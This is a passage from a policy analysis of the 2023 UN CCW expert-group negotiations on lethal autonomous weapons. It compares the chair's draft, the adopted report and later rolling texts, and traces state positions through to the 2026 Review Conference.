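This objection is serious when applied to the chair's draft. The parts of paragraph 20 that merely repeat IHL add nothing, and the rest creates duties that states have not accepted, in a body with no power to make law. Damico's text would not have been binding, but governments and lawyers could later have cited a "must" adopted by consensus as evidence of what IHL requires. A state that rejects the duty therefore has good reason to oppose the word "must".

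Russia had been making related arguments for years. Russia (2018) complained of "speculative discussions divorced from reality", because no such weapons were in operation and the Group had no working definition. By 2023 the first reason was weaker, because armed forces were already using weapons with autonomous functions in current wars. The Group still had no working definition, although paragraph 19 of the draft was an attempt to provide one.

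In a paper for the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019), Russia argued that highly automated weapons can hit military objects more accurately and so make unintended strikes on civilians less likely. It suggested using them to guard nuclear power stations, dams and bridges. A rule that is too broad might deny armies a tool that spares civilians. The draft carries little of that risk, because a state could use any weapon whose effects it can foresee and control, and an accurate weapon should meet that standard more easily.

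Russia preferred to let each government apply the existing rules for itself. In its 2025 submission to the UN, Russia said that its forces adhere strictly to IHL, that they had adopted a concept for weapons with AI in 2022, and that Russian legislation fully covers the guiding principles agreed in 2019. But Russia did not want to end the Geneva talks, and a year earlier it had described the CCW as the best-suited format for the subject.

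Acheson (2023), in *Time to Leave the CCW Chatbox*, accused the United States and Russia of circular reasoning. Acheson argued that governments call existing law sufficient but also say it contains no inherent ban on autonomous weapons because it does not mention them, so the law can never develop. "Circular" is a little unfair, since general rules often govern things their drafters never imagined. The better reply is that states disagree about what the general rules require. The Oxford institute that held a side event on 16 May pointed out that states differ even on the state of mind needed to break the ban on attacking civilians. Even if existing law is enough, states still have to work out how it applies to a machine that chooses the target.

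The United States agrees with Russia that existing law is enough, but the two governments differed over whether the Group should put in writing what that law requires. The United States had helped write draft articles that spelled out the requirements of international humanitarian law, and it signed the joint statement.

Russian delegates spoke for more than 39 minutes on the morning of 17 May 2023, in a meeting of under three hours, according to UNOG's *2022 Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on emerging technologies* (2023), a speaking log from the UN's Geneva office with the wrong year in its title. This can be compared with the logs for three other meetings that week.

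| Meeting | Length (h:min) | Russia (min:sec) | Next-longest delegation (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May, morning | 2:54 | 12:33 | China, 11:04 |
| 16 May, afternoon | 3:00 | 34:24 | United States, 16:58 |
| 17 May, morning | 2:52 | 39:20 | Pakistan, 12:37 |
| 18 May, afternoon | 2:19 | 9:43 | United States, 8:35 |

These figures measure only speaking time, so they can't show whether a delegate was reading out amendments line by line or stalling. Some of the time may have gone on procedure. On the afternoon of 16 May, UNOG recorded the European Union speaking for nine seconds before the chair stepped in and Russia spoke for almost four minutes. Stop Killer Robots wrote that Russia repeatedly interrupted the EU, which was "ultimately prevented from speaking". Later that afternoon, the EU spoke for about three minutes. But the logs for the morning of 17 May and the afternoon of 18 May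 show no speech by the EU, the ICRC or any campaign group.

India's objection was more about timing. On 10 March, before the draft existed, its ambassador, Anupam Ray, told the Group that he was not certain there was "a critical mass of agreement on substance to elaborate a framework". In *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at Group of Governmental Experts*, Ray (2023) asked that the report faithfully record the points on which states diverged. He said his government needed time to consult military, technical and legal officials, businesses and the public. Damico planned to annex a summary of the discussions under his own responsibility, but the body of his draft presents only elements for agreement. In March 2024 India said that it favoured binding rules in principle for arms control, but that autonomous weapons needed much more work first. It said it could meanwhile support a political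 instrument based on the guiding principles. Ray had described his views on the report as similar to those of Japan's ambassador, and Japan signed the joint statement in May, so a state that was cautious in March did not necessarily go on to oppose the draft.

Israel's view that IHL does not require human control would count against paragraph 21(d) and perhaps paragraph 23. China's position is difficult to determine. According to UNOG, it gave the longest speech of any delegation on the morning of 16 May. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme that Acheson leads, reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 4* that China gave conditional support to a ban on fully autonomous weapons that November, and that Türkiye preferred to keep the subject in the CCW. Neither position is an argument against Damico's text.

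## What was cut, what was added and why it mattered

On the morning of 16 May, China objected that the characterisation in paragraph 19 was unclear. Boulanin records the objection in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* and follows the debate through the UN's video of the session. By the early hours of Saturday, delegations had removed the characterisation and most of the rest of Damico's text.

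### The last two days

UN Web TV's *9th Meeting, 2nd Session Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) lists a second reading of all five sections of the report for the morning of Friday 19 May, and *10th Meeting, 2nd Session Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) lists the report's adoption for the afternoon. Little of this happened in open session. According to Stop Killer Robots, Damico invited a select group of states to a long informal meeting after the formal one closed at 6 pm on Thursday, and the talks stayed informal through Friday. He returned to formal business at 5.50 pm, ten minutes before the scheduled end. The UN's video of that afternoon runs for nearly three hours, but the passage Boulanin cites comes 2 hours and 46 minutes in, which fits the campaign's account.

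The delegations then went back to informal talks. Russia asked for campaigners and the ICRC to leave the room. Many states objected, and earlier CCW meetings had let such groups stay, but Damico ruled that they must go. Moyes writes that observer states had to leave too. Angola, Iran and Singapore were attending as observers. The consensus rule may explain Damico's decision. The scheduled time had run out, and if Russia had refused to continue, the Group could have been left with no substantive report, as in 2021.

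States adopted the report at about 1 am on Saturday, although its last paragraph gives the date as Friday 19 May. That paragraph refers only to the chair's draft as orally amended, and the annexed list of documents includes no intermediate version. Boulanin mentions several revisions, and there is evidence of one in Austria's complaint on Thursday afternoon that "human control" had been shortened to "control". The draft of 6 May did not contain the phrase "human control", so delegations had apparently added it during the week and then removed it. Outsiders can follow the arguments up to Thursday evening, but they cannot tell which concessions states exchanged on Friday.

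### The two texts compared

The conclusions shrank from fifteen paragraphs to eight. The table compares Damico's draft with the adopted report, published in French as GGE on LAWS's *Rapport du Groupe d’experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), and with the rolling text, the draft elements of an instrument, which the Group has been revising since 2024.

| Subject | Chair's draft | Adopted report | Rolling text, December 2025 |
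|---|---|---|---|
| Characterisation | Identify, select, track and apply force without further human intervention | None; a future one should allow for changes in technology | Identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention |
| Prohibition | No deployment or use if effects "cannot be anticipated and controlled" | No use if "incapable of being used in compliance with IHL" | Both rules, but with "limited" for "controlled" |
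| Human role | Ability to interrupt or disable, where feasible | "Control" is needed | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed |
| Predictability, explainability, traceability | Required to a sufficient degree | Absent | The words are absent, some of the content is present |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and scale | "Must", where appropriate | "Should", when necessary | "Should", with a limit on the number of engagements |
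| Legal review | Is the weapon capable of lawful use? | Would the law forbid its use in some or all circumstances? | The adopted test, plus review of significant changes |
| Accountability | Five measures | Operator training only | Investigation, reporting and individual accountability |
| Risk assessment | Three paragraphs | Absent | Testing and measures against bias |

The rolling text was provisional, since nothing in it counted as agreed until everything was. The last column shows how far the Group had got by the end of 2025. States went less far in the report the Group adopted in September 2026, which *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls "heavily watered-down".

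### Which weapons

Damico had worded the characterisation partly to suit Türkiye and India, which wanted conceptual clarity. Russia opposed it because it believed the Group had not discussed the question enough. The adopted report instead uses the UN's stock phrase about weapons "based on emerging technologies", and the ICRC concluded that the scope of the whole text was unsettled. An air force could accept the whole text and still argue that its munition used established technology and was therefore not covered.

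The rolling text largely fixes this. It also specifies that a weapon still fits the characterisation when a human operator has set the target's parameters, which partly addresses Sri Lanka's concern about token human involvement. Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* found that an earlier version "broadly captures" the systems that states must regulate. The resemblance to Damico's wording is weak evidence of his influence, because the ICRC and others had long described autonomous weapons in much the same way. States reserved the right to exclude certain types of system later.

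### Whether the ban was circular

Stop Killer Robots called the adopted ban "a meaningless tautology" and Moyes called it "circular". Even Boulanin, who viewed the outcome more favourably, found the ban "rather tautological".

The charge is mostly right. If no use of a weapon can comply with IHL, every use of it is already illegal, and the ban forbids nothing new. A rule of this form could still add something if it named the weapons that fail the test. It could also ban building or buying them, which the rules on attacks do not cover. The ICRC pointed out that the adopted sentence gives no guidance on types of weapon and covers only use. It concluded that the ban "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks".

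The ICRC also thought the ban arguably misses weapons that are unlawful in some circumstances but not all. This gap is serious because most hard cases are of this kind. The radar-hunting munition is lawful over empty desert, so the adopted ban has no bearing on whether an air force may launch it beside blocks of flats. Damico's sentence also relied on IHL, and a critic could call it circular too, but its test gave commanders a question to answer before each attack.

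The ban also predated the draft. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the Group had concluded in 2019 that states must not use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, or is "otherwise incapable" of lawful use. The 2023 sentence keeps only the third condition.

States had criticized Damico's version from two sides. At least 13, including Germany, Sweden, Pakistan and Cuba, complained that it lacked any reference to ethics and human control. Austria, Cuba and Ecuador wanted the ban to cover weapons without the qualities in paragraph 21(d), much as Sri Lanka did. The United States opposed that addition, and Russia proposed deleting the whole sentence. Russia's objection probably led to the removal of a phrase that came from the American-led draft articles, since the critics on the other side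 wanted to add to the sentence.

The sentence later returned in the GGE on LAWS rolling text of December 2025, which prohibits use where effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" and otherwise follows Damico's wording closely. Both texts may draw on the American-led articles, but Damico had made the test a ban on use. Additional Protocol I uses "limited" in its rule against indiscriminate attacks, which probably made the word easier for government lawyers to accept than "controlled". The rolling text also restores the full 2019 ban and provides that states "shall refrain from manufacturing" or acquiring weapons that cannot be used lawfully, with an exception for training and countermeasures. That addition would answer much of the charge of redundancy.

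### What the agreement was worth

The adopted report was a modest advance given what the consensus rule allows and what the Group achieved in 2021 and 2022, though campaigners judged it against what most states wanted. Russia accepted a text that contained a ban, a statement that control was needed and a list of limits. The ICRC criticised the result but described it as "a structure of non-binding prohibitions and limitations" that could form the basis for new international rules. Boulanin thought it reflected the spirit of the two-tiered approach.

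In Moyes's less charitable explanation, Russia and the United States conceded just enough "to keep other states on the hook", because a complete failure would have made a process outside the CCW more likely. This is plausible, but the concessions are still a gain even if the two governments made them for tactical reasons.

The tactic only partly worked, if the aim was to keep the subject in Geneva. On 1 November 2023 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for an Austrian-led resolution to put autonomous weapons on the Assembly's own agenda. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted in favour, on condition that the resolution referred to the Group as the main forum.

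### Control and predictability

American and British diplomats objected to paragraph 23, on the ability to interrupt a weapon. They argued that IHL contains no such requirement and that the paragraph would hold autonomous weapons to a higher standard than other weapons. They had a point about existing law, which allows artillery shells even though gunners can't recall them. But a shell lands within minutes on a spot that a person chose, while a loitering munition may select its target an hour after launch. That seems a good reason for a higher standard.

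States agreed to say that control is "needed to uphold compliance with international law". Stop Killer Robots complained that the report does not explain what control requires. Even without "human" in front of it, though, the word "control" was a gain over the Group's 2019 statement on human judgement. The rolling text combines judgement and control and lists measures for achieving them.

In Geneva, the United States and Britain opposed including predictability and related qualities, such as reliability and traceability, on the ground that these terms have no basis in IHL. Russia and Israel agreed. Yet the Pentagon had included reliability and traceability in its own principles for military AI in 2020, and the British defence ministry had set out principles for responsible AI in 2022. A government can revise its own policy whenever it likes but cannot so easily revise an international commitment,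 so the two positions are less inconsistent than they look. Austria and Mexico replied that the CCW exists to continue the codification of IHL, so a term's absence from present law is no reason to keep it out. Their argument was good but unlikely to move governments that did not want the law to expand.

The words "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" do not appear in the rolling text, but some of what they stood for does. Under the rolling text, states should ensure that those responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate its effects, test it in realistic simulations and provide understandable interfaces. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A munition that adds trucks to its target list by itself would fail this measure, whereas Damico's draft left each state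 to decide what was appropriate.

### Limits on use

Acheson quotes the phrase "when necessary, states should" as an example of how the adopted report turns commitments into suggestions. Stop Killer Robots went further, saying the paragraph arguably weakens existing law because it lets states decide whether to set any limits. A non-binding report cannot reduce a legal duty, and the same paragraph begins by requiring states to comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle. But "should" understates the law, because a commander must limit the area of operation where an attack would otherwise be unlawful. The ICRC similarly wrote that users "must take these actions" to comply with IHL, and that militaries generally take them already.

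The adopted report is stricter than Damico's draft in one respect. It calls for limits on the types of target, where he would have let a state merely "affect" them. Delegations dropped his reference to self-destruct and similar mechanisms, but it has returned in the rolling text. That text adds that states should restrict the use of autonomous weapons to "military objects". Taken literally, this would rule out attacks on people, although it is only a "should" and states may not all read it that way.

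ICRC (2026) continues to ask for stricter constraints. It argues that users must ensure that every possible strike complies with IHL for as long as the weapon is active, which they can do only by keeping the number of potential outcomes small. It sees particular difficulty with objects that are military only by purpose or use. A school can become a military objective if soldiers use it as a base, for example, but a sensor working from a stored target profile will often fail to detect the change.

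### Legal review, ethics and accountability

Two passages added to the adopted report closely follow the guiding principles of 2019, so delegations were returning to text they had already accepted. One sets the test for legal reviews that Sri Lanka had asked for, which is stricter than Damico's. The other provides that the UN Charter and relevant ethical perspectives should guide the Group's work. The reference to ethics concerns the Group's future discussions and places no requirement on a state that is designing a weapon. The rolling text goes slightly further by including "due regard for ethical considerations" among the measures for ensuring human judgement and control.

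Acheson objected that a state whose review finds a weapon unlawful does not have to give it up and is only encouraged to share best practices. The objection is right about development, which the adopted report does not prohibit, but weaker about use, because the review would have identified a prohibition that already binds the state. The rolling text keeps the test and adds a review of later modifications that significantly affect how a weapon finds and engages targets, which Damico's draft did not cover.

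The material on accountability and risk assessment was cut most heavily. Of what Damico had written on the two subjects, only the training of operators remained. On 17 May Russia argued that these matters were each state's prerogative and needed no common standard. India criticised the language on attributing responsibility and opposed the proposed mechanism for investigating incidents.

By December 2025 the rolling text had restored much of this, some of it in firmer language. Under it, states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may involve IHL violations, where Damico had written "should". It also brings back the responsible chain of command and measures against automation bias and unintended bias. The wording on incidents is close to Damico's paragraph 24(e), but the American-led draft articles also covered incident reporting, so his draft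 may not be the source.

### The mandate

Delegations also had to decide what the Group should do next. The United States held that the existing mandate was flexible enough and that the Group had not exhausted it. The United States and a few others also questioned Damico's proposal to "develop" a single set of measures. Austria, Cuba, Panama and the Philippines wanted a new mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The Group could not agree, and its report recommended only that the treaty's members decide by consensus in November.

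Acheson predicted that Russia would hold the Group to ten days of meetings and that the mandate would barely change. Reaching Critical Will reported that the members discussed the mandate only behind closed doors. They gave the Group 20 days over two years, which was close to Acheson's prediction. But they also asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which went further than the "possible measures" of the previous mandate. Like Damico's proposal, this wording pointed towards a single text, though Boulanin calls it compromise language and does not attribute it to Damico.

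The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026, had to decide whether negotiations should follow. According to Løvold, a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. By Thursday evening the key parts were in square brackets, and on Friday delegates were discussing a "framework protocol" that few of them could explain. At about 2 am on Saturday they considered a weaker text, to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Damico had tried to set out an approach that combined prohibitions and restrictions in his 2023 draft.

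Both had gone by 3.30 am. Ziegler (2026) notes in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the conference of the treaty's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. They decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Damico had written his draft under a November 2022 mandate that also used the verb "elaborate".
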